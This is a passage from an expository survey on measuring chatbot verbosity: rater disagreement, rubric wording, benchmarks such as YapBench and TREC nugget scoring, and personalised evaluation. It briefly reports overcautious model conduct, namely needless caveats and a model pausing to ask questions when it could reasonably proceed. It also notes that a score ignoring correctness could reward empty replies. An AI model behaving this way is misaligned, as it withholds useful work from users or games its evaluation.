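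People can reasonably value a long answer without reading all of it, but scanning can make them miss important parts. The chatbots sometimes asked for more information to make the next answer more useful, and only one of ten participants answered these questions directly. Some hadn't noticed them, and others took them as rhetorical.

The interviews involved 11 participants, all in the United States, so they can't establish how common this behaviour is. The researchers relied partly on what people said about their own reading, and they didn't vary length separately from the chatbot's other features. Still, the interviews show that the same person can praise a long answer and read only parts of it, which is consistent with Chang and colleagues' eye-tracking results. A favourable rating is therefore weak evidence that the reader used the detail.

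### How often raters split, and over what

Raters prefer longer answers on average, but they disagree a good deal. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. In MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs, four annotators chose between the answers in each pair. HelpSteer2, which Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) created at Nvidia, has about 12,000 pairs in its unfiltered form. Three to five annotators per pair scored each answer separately for helpfulness, and Zhang and colleagues treated a higher score as a preference for that answer.

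A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless every preference was slight or a tie. Annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it.

To find out why, the researchers read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair could have more than one cause, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

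| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the chatbot is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

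Verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. In one MultiPref example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person's taste. Combining the percentages suggests that raters disagreed at least partly over verbosity in about 15% of all MultiPref pairs and 11% of HelpSteer2 pairs. These figures are rough because the researchers developed the categories on 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and tested them on another 50.

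A request is underspecified when the two answers follow different but valid readings of it. When a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one chatbot gave a speech in character as a database and the other produced a command prompt. The necklace question has a related problem, since the user didn't say how much advice they wanted. Zhang and colleagues classify it under verbosity, but a few more words from the user might have settled both disagreements. Still, raters who disagree about the database answers want different tasks done, while those who disagree about the necklace answers want different amounts of the same thing.

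Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences and not careless annotation. But they inferred the causes by reading the answers afterwards, without asking the annotators. Some disagreement between raters could also arise because the same person chooses differently on different days. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember details about their users, ten participants repeated some of their comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 cases.

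The evidence of lasting differences between raters is better for length. In PRISM, Chen and colleagues found that people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight when they rated later ones, and that people who had asked for longer answers gave it more. At least 24% of participants asked for more length or detail at some point, and at least 7% asked for less. The true figures are probably higher, because the program that searched for these requests missed most of the indirect ones.

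### What a vote or an average does to a split

Suppose that 60% of users prefer the long answer to the necklace question and 40% prefer the short one. If three randomly chosen raters vote, the majority will favour the long answer with a probability of

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648,

or about 65%. With five raters the figure is 68%, and with 101 it is about 98%. Adding raters makes the verdict more reliable as a report of what most people want, but it also makes the 40% disappear from the result.

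Keeping every individual vote preserves the 60/40 split at first. The Bradley–Terry model would give the long answer a lead of log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41 points, which correctly represents a 60% chance of winning. The split is lost when a developer trains a chatbot to get the highest score. Even a small lead favors giving the long answer every time, so unless something else in the training prevents this, four users in ten get the version they like less.

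Averaging scores can produce a different winner. In this invented example, ten raters score three answers from 1 to 5.

| Raters | Long answer | Medium answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six who like detail | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Four who like brevity | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Average | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

In a pairwise vote, the long answer beats the medium one six to four. The medium answer has the highest average, although nobody likes it best. It may be a good compromise if every user has to receive the same answer, but a poor one if the chatbot could find out which kind of user it was talking to. The averages also don't show how much raters disagree: the long answer's average is only 0.2 points lower than the medium one's, but raters are sharply divided over the long answer and unanimous about the medium one.

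Zhang and colleagues found that scoring models trained in the usual way still clearly favor one answer when annotators disagree about which is better. One model, trained on combined HelpSteer2 scores, rated the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed and 1.22 points apart when they disagreed. A model used as a judge picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs where annotators disagreed and 73% of those where they agreed.

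The researchers addressed this by having the scoring model predict a range of opinion for each answer, with a mean and a variance, instead of a single number. On MultiPref, this version predicted individual preferences with 66% accuracy, about the same as a standard model. It was better at identifying which pairs raters disagreed on, scoring 0.62 against the standard model's 0.46 on a measure where chance is 0.5. That is still far from reliable, but a developer could use it to set aside some of the disputed pairs instead of training on them as if raters had agreed.

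### Agreement on verbosity and on helpfulness

Raters might agree more if they only had to say how wordy an answer is, without deciding whether they like it. HelpSteer2 makes it possible to check, because about 1,000 annotators scored answers for both verbosity and helpfulness on five-point scales. Wang and colleagues measured their agreement with a statistic called quadratic weighted Cohen's kappa, which can be written as

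κ = 1 − D_observed / D_chance.

D_observed is the average squared difference between two raters' scores for the same answer. D_chance is the average squared difference if their scores were paired at random. Because the differences are squared, a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If two raters differ by one point on half of the answers and agree on the rest, D_observed is 0.5. If random pairing would give an average of 2, kappa is 0.75.

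| Stage of the HelpSteer2 project | Helpfulness | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| First round of scores | 0.465 | 0.342 |
| After clearer guidelines and quality checks | 0.706 | 0.536 |
| Final dataset | 0.791 | 0.548 |

Raters agreed less on verbosity than on helpfulness at every stage. The gap in the last row is exaggerated because the final step removed answers whose helpfulness scores were more than two points apart, with no similar filter for verbosity. The first row is a fairer comparison, and the gap there is smaller.

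Kappa can be lower for verbosity than for helpfulness even when raters are about equally far apart in points, because it compares their disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance (D_chance). Verbosity scores had a standard deviation of 0.76, compared with 1.27 for helpfulness, so D_chance was smaller and the same gap between raters reduced kappa more. If individual raters' scores were spread about as widely as these published scores, the final kappas imply a typical gap of about 0.7 points on verbosity and 0.8 on helpfulness. Because the answers differed less in verbosity, a similar amount of disagreement did more to obscure the differences between them.

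Judging verbosity is also harder than counting words because raters must first decide how much the user wanted. The guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a later dataset in the series, tell raters to judge verbosity against what the prompt asked for, so two answers of the same length can get different scores. The top score covers both repetition and "rich and insightful detail", so it marks an answer as long for its question but doesn't show whether the extra material was worth having.

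In HelpSteer2, the correlation between an answer's verbosity and how helpful raters found it was only 0.06, down from 0.26 in the original HelpSteer dataset. The correlation between correctness and helpfulness was 0.94. This contrasts with the public votes, and written guidelines and quality checks may have made these annotators less susceptible to length. But the correlation pools answers to thousands of different prompts, so it could be low even if raters preferred the longer of the two answers to each question. For example, a short answer to an easy question and a long answer to a hard one could both earn full marks.

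## How criteria for detail and brevity are worded

A verbosity score of 2 means little without the rater's instructions. Two careful graders can give the same answer opposite marks if one measures its length and the other judges whether that length is right.

### Scoring how long an answer is

HelpSteer2's verbosity scale runs from 0 ("succinct") to 4 ("verbose"). Wang and colleagues told annotators to give a 0 to an answer that is as concise as possible and adds nothing beyond the request. A 1 is for a fairly short answer that could still be trimmed, and a 2 is for one of average length. A 3 is for a fairly long answer that could still be added to before it became fully detailed or rambling. A 4 is for one that is lengthy, wordy or full of extra detail.

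A one-sentence answer can be rated average for verbosity if the question needs only one word. In one example from the guidelines, a user supplies a paragraph about a song and asks whether it contains any religious comments, yes or no. The answer "No" gets 0 for verbosity and 4 out of 4 for helpfulness, while "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" gets 2 for verbosity and 3 for helpfulness. The better answer here has the lowest verbosity score, so the middle of the scale is not a target.

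A low verbosity score isn't always good, though. Another example compares two answers to a request for ways to prevent and treat eczema. A list of about 20 suggestions gets 4 for verbosity and 3 for helpfulness. The other, which blames eczema on poor hygiene and a tainted soul, gets 1 for both.

The scale also has no level for an answer that is too short. "Pinch your nose", as a complete reply to the nosebleed question, would presumably get a 0, just like the perfect "No" about the song. Annotators instead tick boxes elsewhere in the form, for missing or irrelevant information under correctness and for repetition under coherence. An evaluator has to combine several of these ratings to find out whether an answer was too long for its purpose.

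Developers may still want one number for training or ranking. When Wang and colleagues tested a scoring model trained on HelpSteer2, they combined its five predicted ratings using these weights:

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence + 0.55 × complexity − 0.4 × verbosity.

They chose the weights by searching for the combination that did best on RewardBench, a test of whether scoring models pick the better of two answers. The verbosity rating only describes length, but its negative weight makes it a penalty. If added detail raises an answer's correctness and verbosity ratings by one point each, its total score still rises by 0.4. But if two answers tie on the other four ratings, the shorter one always wins, even when the user asked for something long.

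Later papers have changed the scale's numbering or description. *HelpSteer3-Preference* numbers the levels from 1 to 5, so a 2 means "pretty short" there but "average length" in HelpSteer2. *SAGE* (2025), which presents a system for testing chatbots with simulated users, gives a model judge the original five levels almost word for word, but describes the scale as measuring how concise the message is and whether it uses more words than needed. A judge that followed this description might give a concise message a high score, while the levels require a low one.

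### Scoring whether the length is right

A scale of fit puts the right amount in the middle, with too little on one side and too much on the other. Kamoda, Asai and colleagues (2025) used a three-level version in *Quantifying the Influence of Evaluation Aspects on Long-Form Response Assessment*. Paid online workers rated the amount of information in an answer as −1 (not enough), 0 (sufficient) or 1 (too much). They rated 1,200 answers to 300 questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", half written by forum users and half generated by ChatGPT in May 2023. Three workers rated each answer and also scored its accuracy, formality and overall acceptability.

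To see how much each rating mattered, the researchers fitted a model that predicts overall acceptability, on a scale from 0 to 3. It can be written as

acceptability = 3 − 2.05 × (3 − F)/3 − 0.74 × |A| − 0.34 × |S|,

where F is accuracy from 0 to 3, A is the amount of information, and S is formality, which also runs from −1 to 1. An accurate answer in a suitable style loses 0.74 points if every worker finds it too thin, which leaves 2.26. An answer with the right amount of information that is completely inaccurate gets only 0.95. On answers that the researchers had set aside for testing, the predictions correlated strongly with the workers' ratings (0.85).

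The vertical bars in the formula remove the minus sign, so the model treats too much information as exactly as bad as too little. The data may not support that, because Kamoda and colleagues report that human-written answers often lacked information, while ChatGPT's usually had about the right amount. The weight of 0.74 therefore probably describes the penalty for too little information better than the penalty for too much.

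Averages hide disagreement here too, because opposite complaints cancel out. The top-voted forum answer to why people hate the sound of their own recorded voice averaged 0.3 for amount. That could mean one worker found it too full and two found it sufficient, or two found it too full and one found it too thin.

Some scales that seem to measure whether an answer has the right amount of detail only penalize excess. *Grahak-Nyay* (2025), which describes a chatbot for consumer complaints, has experts rate brevity from 1 to 5. A 5 means that the response was succinct and "included only the essential information", and lower scores mean more unnecessary material. No score is for an answer that is too short. The top level is also ambiguous, because "only the essential information" might mean all of the essential points and nothing else, or merely nothing inessential. On the second reading, an answer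 with one of five essential points would qualify. The scale also takes off marks for unnecessary questions to the user, so an expert has to decide whether a request for more details was a sensible step before giving advice.

Other rubrics mention both too much and too little detail but grade them together with other qualities. Google Cloud's *Metric prompt templates for model-based evaluation* includes a sample rubric for summaries, under which a concise summary should keep the key information "without being too verbose or terse". The judge gives one score from 1 to 5 for conciseness, fluency and several other qualities together. A summary gets a 3 if it is neither very concise nor fluent, so a fluent summary that is too long has no obvious place on the scale. A developer also couldn't tell from a low score whether to make the summaries longer or shorter.

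### When a judge uses the wrong scale

"Verbosity" can mean how long and detailed an answer is or how appropriate its length and detail are, and researchers sometimes switch between the two meanings. HelpSteer2's guidelines use the first meaning, so a more verbose answer is a longer one. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) reports a human study that used HelpSteer2 but told workers that verbosity meant "how appropriate the length and level of detail is". The workers then had to choose the answer that better matched a preference giving helpfulness and verbosity equal weight.

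Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) document this kind of confusion in detail in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, which mainly studies whether language models can predict and describe their own behaviour. In one experiment, they had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, rate the verbosity of chatbot answers. They compared its ratings with reference scores from HelpSteer2's validation set, which measure the amount of detail in an answer.

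The researchers gave the judge a deliberately flawed rubric instead of HelpSteer2's scale, to test whether another model, Claude Opus 4.6, could repair the rubric. It described six qualities of a helpful answer, including thoroughness and brevity, and mentioned verbosity only in its heading. Each request labeled 0 as worst and 4 as best, although neither end of HelpSteer2's scale is better than the other. Opus revised the rubric after every ten ratings. In some runs it received the individual ratings and reference scores, and in others it received only the judge's overall accuracy and the judge's account of how it had decided.

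According to those accounts, the judge used the numbers in several ways. It gave a very short answer a 4, treating brevity as the best kind of verbosity, and in the same batch gave a long list a 3, treating more detail as better. The reference score for both was 2. A version of the judge that the researchers had trained to predict its own output described 4 as very concise and 0 as overly long, the reverse of HelpSteer2's scale. A model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong, but the ratings were clearly far from the reference scores.

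Opus also had to guess what the scores meant. In one run, the judge's account showed that most reference scores were 2, so Opus took 2 to mean the right amount of detail and wrote a scale that rates how appropriate the amount of detail is. The table gives shortened versions of both scales.

| Score | Amount, in HelpSteer2 | Fit, in the rubric written by Opus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | As concise as it can be | Far too brief to be useful |
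| 1 | Fairly short, could lose some words | Somewhat too brief |
| 2 | Average length | The right amount of detail |
| 3 | On the long side, could still take more | Some unnecessary detail or mild repetition |
| 4 | Lengthy, through repetition or rich detail | Far too long, with filler or irrelevant content |

The two scales often give the same number, so the mistake is hard to notice, but it can still produce bad rules. One user asked for an example of a step in GitHub Actions, a tool for automating software tasks, and the answer was a piece of code with a short explanation. Its reference score was 1, which in HelpSteer2 means only that it was fairly short. Opus interpreted the 1 as meaning that practical details were missing, and eventually wrote a rule telling the judge to give a 1 whenever the user would need to ask a follow-up question.

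In another case, the user asked for a chemical symbol and the answer added facts about silicon. The judge followed the new rubric and gave the answer a 3 for unnecessary detail. The reference score was 2, so Opus added a rule that relevant extra facts are appropriate. The rubric was meant to judge whether the detail fit the question, but Opus revised it to match scores for the amount of detail, which made it more tolerant of padding.

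Zeng and colleagues tested the final rubrics on 75 more answers. They report the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the judge's scores and the reference scores.

| Judge | What Opus saw | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Judge's own account | 0.813 |
| Original | Individual results | 0.427 |
| Trained to predict its output | Judge's own account | 0.613 |
| Trained to predict its output | Individual results | 2.800 |

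The first row shows the run with the scale of fit. In the third row, Opus had correctly worked out that higher scores meant more text. In the last row, it tried a scale where 4 meant perfectly suited to the question, but ended with a scale for overall quality. Its typical error in that run was about 1.7 points. Verbosity scores in HelpSteer2 have a mean of 2.00 and a standard deviation of 0.757, so a judge that gave every answer a 2 would have a mean squared error of about 0.57 if the test answers were typical. Only one of the four runs did better than that.

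These figures come from one rating and one random seed, and Zeng and colleagues call the example illustrative. They had also built the confusion into the starting rubric, so the experiment doesn't show how often judges misread a well-written scale. It does show that when most reference scores are the same, a judge can have a low error without understanding the scale. A developer could avoid much of this confusion by giving the judge the original definition of every level.

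### Writing items for one question

A checklist replaces the scale with separate yes-or-no decisions. HelpSteer2 contains some general ones, such as "Key information is missing" and "Contains irrelevant information", which annotators tick if they apply. These boxes suit any question, but each annotator has to work out what the key information is. An expert who writes a rubric for one question can settle that beforehand. For the nosebleed question, a physician might include these two items, which are invented:

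- The answer tells the user to get medical help at once if the nosebleed followed a blow to the head.
- The answer leaves out medical names and classifications that the user doesn't need in order to stop the bleeding.

The item about a blow to the head is presence-based, because an answer meets it by including something, while the item about medical names is absence-based. The short answer from the opening example fails the first item and passes the second, and the long answer does the reverse. Which answer scores higher depends on how many points each item carries.

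A grader can check for the warning about head injuries by finding one sentence, but checking for unnecessary medical names requires reading the whole answer and deciding whether the user needs each name. To write an item about what an answer should leave out, the physician also has to predict what chatbots will include. A physician who has seen an answer about Kiesselbach's plexus may exclude anatomy, but the next chatbot may write about the history of nosebleeds instead. A broad item against irrelevant material would cover both but leave more to the grader's judgment.

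"Is concise" is broader still. Suppose an answer about a painkiller is graded on the items "mentions the dose limit" and "is concise". For the dose limit, the grader looks for a statement of the most that a person may take. The physician can settle borderline cases, such as "follow the instructions on the packet", by writing the required figure into the item. To judge conciseness, the grader has to decide what the user needed, which sentences went beyond it, and how much excess is acceptable. Two graders may agree that a fifth of the answer is unnecessary and still disagree on the verdict, because only one of them would tolerate that much.

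HelpSteer2's agreement figures fit this explanation but don't test it directly. In the final dataset, annotators agreed much more on correctness (kappa 0.793) than on verbosity (0.548) or coherence (0.428), which covers redundant and repeated information. But correctness is also a broad rating, not a check for one fact. The narrow spread of verbosity scores also lowers kappa, as does the clustering of coherence scores near the top. A proper test would have the same graders judge the same answers on a specific item and on conciseness.

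A rubric can make conciseness easier to judge by replacing it with something a grader can point to. Opus did this in one of the runs by Zeng and colleagues, after the judge kept giving 3s and 4s to long but useful answers. The revised rubric allowed those scores only if the judge could identify sentences that repeated earlier information. The final version required at least two places where the same information appeared. If the judge couldn't find any repetition, it had to give a 2 "regardless of length".

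Two graders are more likely to agree on whether a sentence repeats an earlier one than on whether an answer is wordy. But a rule against repetition covers only one cause of excess length. The long nosebleed answer barely repeats itself, so it would lose no points for its passages on humidifiers and silver nitrate. A rubric writer could add a rule for each kind of padding, but the checklist would get longer and still miss the kinds nobody thought of.

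### Comparing an answer with the shortest one that would do

YapBench, the benchmark in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, compares each reply with a baseline, the shortest sufficient answer, so no grader has to decide what counts as concise. Its creators shortened each of the 304 baselines until any further cut would make it wrong or unclear. If several short answers were possible, they chose the most common form. They revised or removed prompts when reviewers kept disagreeing about what was sufficient.

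The prompts fall into three categories:

| Category | Number of prompts | Example | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear or nearly empty messages | 60 | ":):):)" | Could you clarify your question? |
| Short factual questions | 126 | Who wrote 1984? | George Orwell |
| Code or commands that fit on one line | 118 | Count lines in file.txt using wc | wc -l file.txt |

For each reply, the excess length is

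max(0, L − B),

where L is the length of the reply in characters, ignoring formatting marks, and B is the length of the baseline. "George Orwell" has 13 characters, counting the space. The reply "George Orwell wrote 1984." has 25, so its excess is 12. A model's score in a category is its median excess there, and its overall score, the YapIndex, is the average of the three medians. The median keeps a few enormous replies from dominating the result.

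In the January 2026 results, more recent or capable models were not always wordier. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, had the lowest overall score at 22.7 characters, followed by Kimi K2 at 44.7 and GPT-4 at 51.2. GPT-5.2 came ninth at 86.8. Among the 57 models with a known release date, newer ones tended to write slightly more, but the correlation was weak (0.21).

The category scores are more informative than the overall ranking because a developer can see from them where each model writes too much. GPT-5.2 had a median excess of 21 characters on code but 190 on unclear messages, where it tended to write much more than a request for clarification. Grok 4 Fast had an excess of only 1.5 characters on code but 153.5 on factual questions, where GPT-5 did best with 8.5.

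The formula counts any reply shorter than the baseline as having no excess. It also doesn't measure correctness, because its creators expected nearly any chatbot to get such easy questions right. A chatbot that wrongly answered "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia would therefore get a perfect score. Leaving out correctness is a reasonable shortcut for a test of verbosity, but a developer who trained a model on this score alone would reward empty replies.

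The method's main limitation is that people must agree on the shortest sufficient answer. They can easily do so when a question asks for an author's name, but when it is about a nosebleed, one physician might require the warning about blood-thinning medicine and another might not. Because all the prompts suit short replies, a low YapIndex is weak evidence of how a model handles questions that need explanation. The creators plan to add tasks where detail is useful, to check that the benchmark doesn't favour excessive brevity.

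Even on easy questions, the baseline reflects a choice about what users want. YapBench would count any extra facts after a chemical symbol as excess, while HelpSteer2's annotators gave the answer about silicon a 2, for average length. YapBench tested the models without the background instructions that companies usually add to their chatbots, so the same models may behave differently in an ordinary chat application.

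### Allowing some length for each fact

An older method can handle questions that have no single shortest answer. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, used it in 2003 for questions such as "Who is Aaron Copland?" Ellen Voorhees describes it in *Overview of the TREC 2003 Question Answering Track*. An assessor listed the facts a good answer might contain, called nuggets, and marked some as vital. The others were acceptable but not required.

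The measure combines coverage of the vital facts with a length allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces, for every listed fact in the answer. If an answer contains *v* of the *V* vital facts and *a* of the acceptable ones, and has a length of *L* characters, then

recall = v / V

allowance = 100 × (v + a)

precision = 1 if L is within the allowance, and allowance / L otherwise

F = (β² + 1) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall).

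β determines how much recall matters compared with precision. TREC used 5 in 2003 and 3 in 2004, both of which strongly favour recall. Each fact counts only once, so repeating a fact makes an answer longer without increasing its length allowance.

In the nosebleed example, suppose the physician marks six of the nine points as vital: leaning forward, pinching the nose, doing so for 10 to 15 minutes, getting help if the bleeding continues, getting help at once after a blow to the head, and seeking advice about blood-thinning medicine. The short answer then has four vital points and one acceptable point, while the long answer has five vital and three acceptable points. The last row of the table is for a hypothetical version of the long answer, padded to 1,600 characters without adding a listed point.

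| Answer | Recall | Length | Allowance | Precision | F with β = 3 | F with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.67 | 151 | 500 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Long | 0.83 | 647 | 800 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Long, with padding | 0.83 | 1,600 | 800 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.63 |

The original long answer receives no penalty for its material on humidifiers, because its eight relevant points give it a large allowance. The padded version is penalized, but with β = 3 it still scores higher than the short answer because it has one more vital point. With β = 1, which gives recall and precision equal weight, the short answer scores much higher. The ranking depends on β, which the evaluators have to choose, and the answers themselves give no basis for choosing it.

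Unlike YapBench, TREC's method gives credit for coverage and lets a fuller answer be longer. It also requires more expert work, since somebody has to list the facts and decide which are vital. The length allowance is the same for a date as for a complicated instruction, and a writer can stay within it by using compressed prose that is hard to read. Even so, the method gives evaluators a definite way to penalize padding without asking graders whether an answer "feels" concise.

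### What developers tell their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, also publish guidance for the models themselves. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should give thorough answers without wasted text and carry out requests that need a long response without objecting to the length. A user can therefore get a long answer by asking for a full report, but when someone asks an ordinary question, the model has to balance detail against brevity.

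Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, ties length mainly to what the person needs. Claude should interpret a request neither too literally nor too liberally, and consider the goal behind it. By default, it should share relevant information, but it may leave out information that isn't useful enough. The constitution also lists needless caveats among the signs of excessive caution. If Claude won't do all of a task, it should say so rather than pass off a weaker result as its best work.

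Both companies want complete answers without padding, and neither sets a word limit for ordinary questions. Some of their guidance would convert easily into checklist items, such as whether an email is complete enough to send or whether an answer discloses that part of the task was left out. "Redundant text" and "needless caveats" are harder to check, for the same reason that "is concise" is. In a reply about nosebleeds, advice about blood thinners is relevant to a patient who takes them but needless for a healthy teenager, and a grader can't tell which of them is asking from the question "My nose is bleeding. What should I do?"

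## Fitting the amount of detail to the user

An explanation that a beginner needs can hinder an expert. Psychologists call this the expertise-reversal effect. In a 1998 experiment, Slava Kalyuga, Paul Chandler and John Sweller gave electrical trainees circuit diagrams, some with explanations written into them and some without. Trainees with little experience learned from the explained diagrams and couldn't make sense of the bare ones. More experienced trainees did better with the bare diagrams and reported less mental effort.

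Cognitive load theory explains the reversal. An expert who already knows what a component does still has to read the explanation and match it to what they know, so text that helps a beginner creates unnecessary work for the expert. Wang and colleagues cite the effect in their study of ChatGPT and Gemini conversations, but it may be weaker for chatbot users, who can skip a paragraph more easily than a trainee can ignore words printed on a diagram. Still, an evaluator can't solve the problem by choosing a medium length, which might give the beginner too little detail and the expert too much.

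### What the chatbot could have known

A grader who knows the user can judge whether an answer fits that user. But it would be unfair to mark a chatbot down for missing something it couldn't have known, so the grader also has to consider what evidence the chatbot had.

A grader can first look for evidence of the user's knowledge in the question itself. Someone who asks "When should I pack an anterior epistaxis in a patient on apixaban?" uses the medical term for a nosebleed and names a blood-thinning drug, so a grader can fairly expect an answer that defines neither. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, includes a sample prompt that instructs the model to match its writing to the background knowledge it can assume from the user's prompt and context. Technical vocabulary can be misleading, though, because a patient may have copied "epistaxis" from a hospital letter. Plain words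 are even weaker evidence of what the user knows, since a doctor with a nosebleed might type "My nose is bleeding". For a question like that, a grader can only expect an answer that suits a general reader.

Earlier turns in the conversation give more evidence of how much detail the user wants or needs. If a user has just asked what a blood thinner is, the next answer should explain other drug terms too. If they wrote "shorter, please", the answers should stay short until the task changes. *PersonaFactor* (2026) varied the number of past items that a small language model, Qwen3-8B, received about each user before answering a question. The model's performance improved quickly with the first few items and then levelled off. It still rose and fell slightly, which the paper attributes to irrelevant or competing preferences. A grader can therefore reasonably expect a chatbot to learn from a few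 relevant messages, but not to find a faint pattern in a year of conversations.

A stated role, such as "I'm a nurse", justifies leaving out basic definitions in nursing but not in tax law. Age, country and other demographic details are much less informative. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) asked three model judges to predict which answers people in the PRISM dataset had preferred. Adding the person's demographic details raised the two smaller judges' accuracy by 3.3 and 1.3 percentage points and lowered the largest judge's from 54.4% to 53.9%.

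Many chatbots also store preferences between conversations. A saved note that someone wants concise answers is good evidence about length, but the chatbot has to decide whether the note applies to the current request. In an example from *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), a user whose stored note says they enjoy a lively home and often host small reunions asks for help with a moody cat. The note made words such as "reunion" and "lively", whose probability was otherwise close to zero, much more likely to appear in the answer. Stored preferences about detail can also affect answers to unrelated requests. Someone who asked for exhaustive comments on a report last month probably doesn't want exhaustive instructions for a nosebleed, so a criterion based on a stored preference should state when it applies.

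If none of this shows what the user needs, the chatbot can ask. A grader can fairly expect a question when the user's reply could greatly change the answer. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) tests this skill with a simulated user whose preferences the chatbot has to discover in conversation. A model judge then checks whether the result satisfies all of them. Real users may not answer, as Google found in its health interviews. OpenAI also warns developers that GPT-6 Astra may stop to ask when the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption and carry on. If a user asks about a nosebleed, the chatbot should give the first-aid steps and then ask about blood thinners, so that someone who ignores the question still gets help.

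### Rubrics written for one person

Once an evaluator has described the user, they can write that description into the criteria. *PrefDisco* (2025) does this by rewriting each level of a scale. In one example, the user's preferred complexity of terminology is 2 out of 5, meaning simple language. An answer full of jargon far above that level scores 1, a mostly accessible answer with some unnecessary technical terms scores 3, and an answer in plain language throughout scores 5. The score then measures how well the answer fits the user, and the judge doesn't have to interpret the user's preference of 2.

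The rewritten levels only describe language that is too technical, so an answer so simplified that it became vague could still get a 5.

A vaguer criterion, such as "the answer suits this user", can also lead a judge to reward answers for looking personalised. *APM* (2026) found that a model judge gave such answers higher scores even when they used no information about the user. For example, an answer might open with "Since you like to get straight to the point" and then continue as it would for anyone else. Giving the judge a profile of the user reduced the score inflation but didn't remove it.

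The benchmark in *APM* avoids the problem by making each principle equally likely to count for or against an answer, depending on the user. Suppose that a chatbot always writes long answers and a judge gives them 9 out of 10 for detail. If a user wants the opposite, the scale reverses and the same answer gets 2. With half the users on each side, the average is

(9 + 2) / 2 = 5.5.

If a more generous judge gave long answers a 10, it would also give them a 1 on the reversed scale, and the average would still be 5.5. A chatbot can therefore score above 5.5 only by adapting to the user. The method assumes that users are evenly divided, which real users probably aren't, so the average measures adaptation rather than how satisfied the public would be.

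Researchers can also have a model learn the criteria from a person's history. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) looks for criteria that hold across a person's different tasks and that separate what suits this person from what merely sounds plausible. To make that distinction, it compares text the user wrote with a model's attempts to personalise an answer for them. This makes sense for a writing assistant but is less suitable for judging explanations, because people who write long emails may not want to read long answers.

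The choice of persona can change which model wins. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) used programming tasks and simulated users with different levels of experience, with models as judges. With the original prompts, GPT-5.1 did worse than the older GPT-4o for the beginner and intermediate personas. When GPT-5.1 rewrote the prompts to suit each persona, the judges strongly preferred its answers for all of them. Its rewrites might have favored its own answers, but another model's rewrites produced mostly similar shifts. A real beginner might still choose differently from a model judge.

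### Whether personal criteria predict a person's choices

A personal rubric is only useful if it predicts a person's choices better than a general rubric does. *PEBS* (2026) trained a general scoring model on 21,474 pairwise preferences from PRISM and tested it on 278 people whose data it had not seen. The model predicted only 64% of their choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

Ryan and colleagues tested whether a few of a person's own choices would help a model judge predict that person's other choices. They took 131 users of Chatbot Arena and 723 participants in PRISM, kept only questions where personal taste seemed likely to matter, and removed pairs of answers on which five model judges largely agreed. In their method, SynthesizeMe, a language model first generates possible reasons why a user chose one answer over another, and the method keeps the explanations that led to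 correct predictions. The model then writes a short persona from those explanations. Finally, the method selects the past choices that best help a judge predict the same person's other choices.

The table gives the accuracy of the largest judge, Llama 3.3 70B, on new choices. The margins of error are about 4 percentage points for Chatbot Arena and 1.2 for PRISM.

| Information about the user | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
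|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Notes from past conversations | 57.6% | 54.2% |
| Written persona | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Selected past choices | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Persona and selected past choices | 62.0% | 57.0% |

The larger model benefited from past choices but not from the written persona. A description such as "prefers thorough, balanced answers" may leave out what decided a particular comparison. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B benefited from personas too, especially when it wrote them using instructions that the larger model had developed. With those instructions and selected past choices, its accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose from 53.7% to 61.6%.

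These scores are lower than the 64% in *PEBS* partly because Ryan and colleagues deliberately kept the difficult cases. The scores also cover every reason for preferring an answer. Ryan and colleagues point out that a choice between two answers doesn't show whether the user liked the content or the presentation.

A newer system writes fresh criteria for each situation. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, give the example of someone who wants brevity while driving but a more expressive style in casual conversation. Their system reads a sample of the user's past choices and any stated preferences, infers a persona for the current situation, and writes weighted criteria to score the answers. Because the inference is unreliable, it repeats the process several times and also scores the answers as similar users might. An answer's final score is

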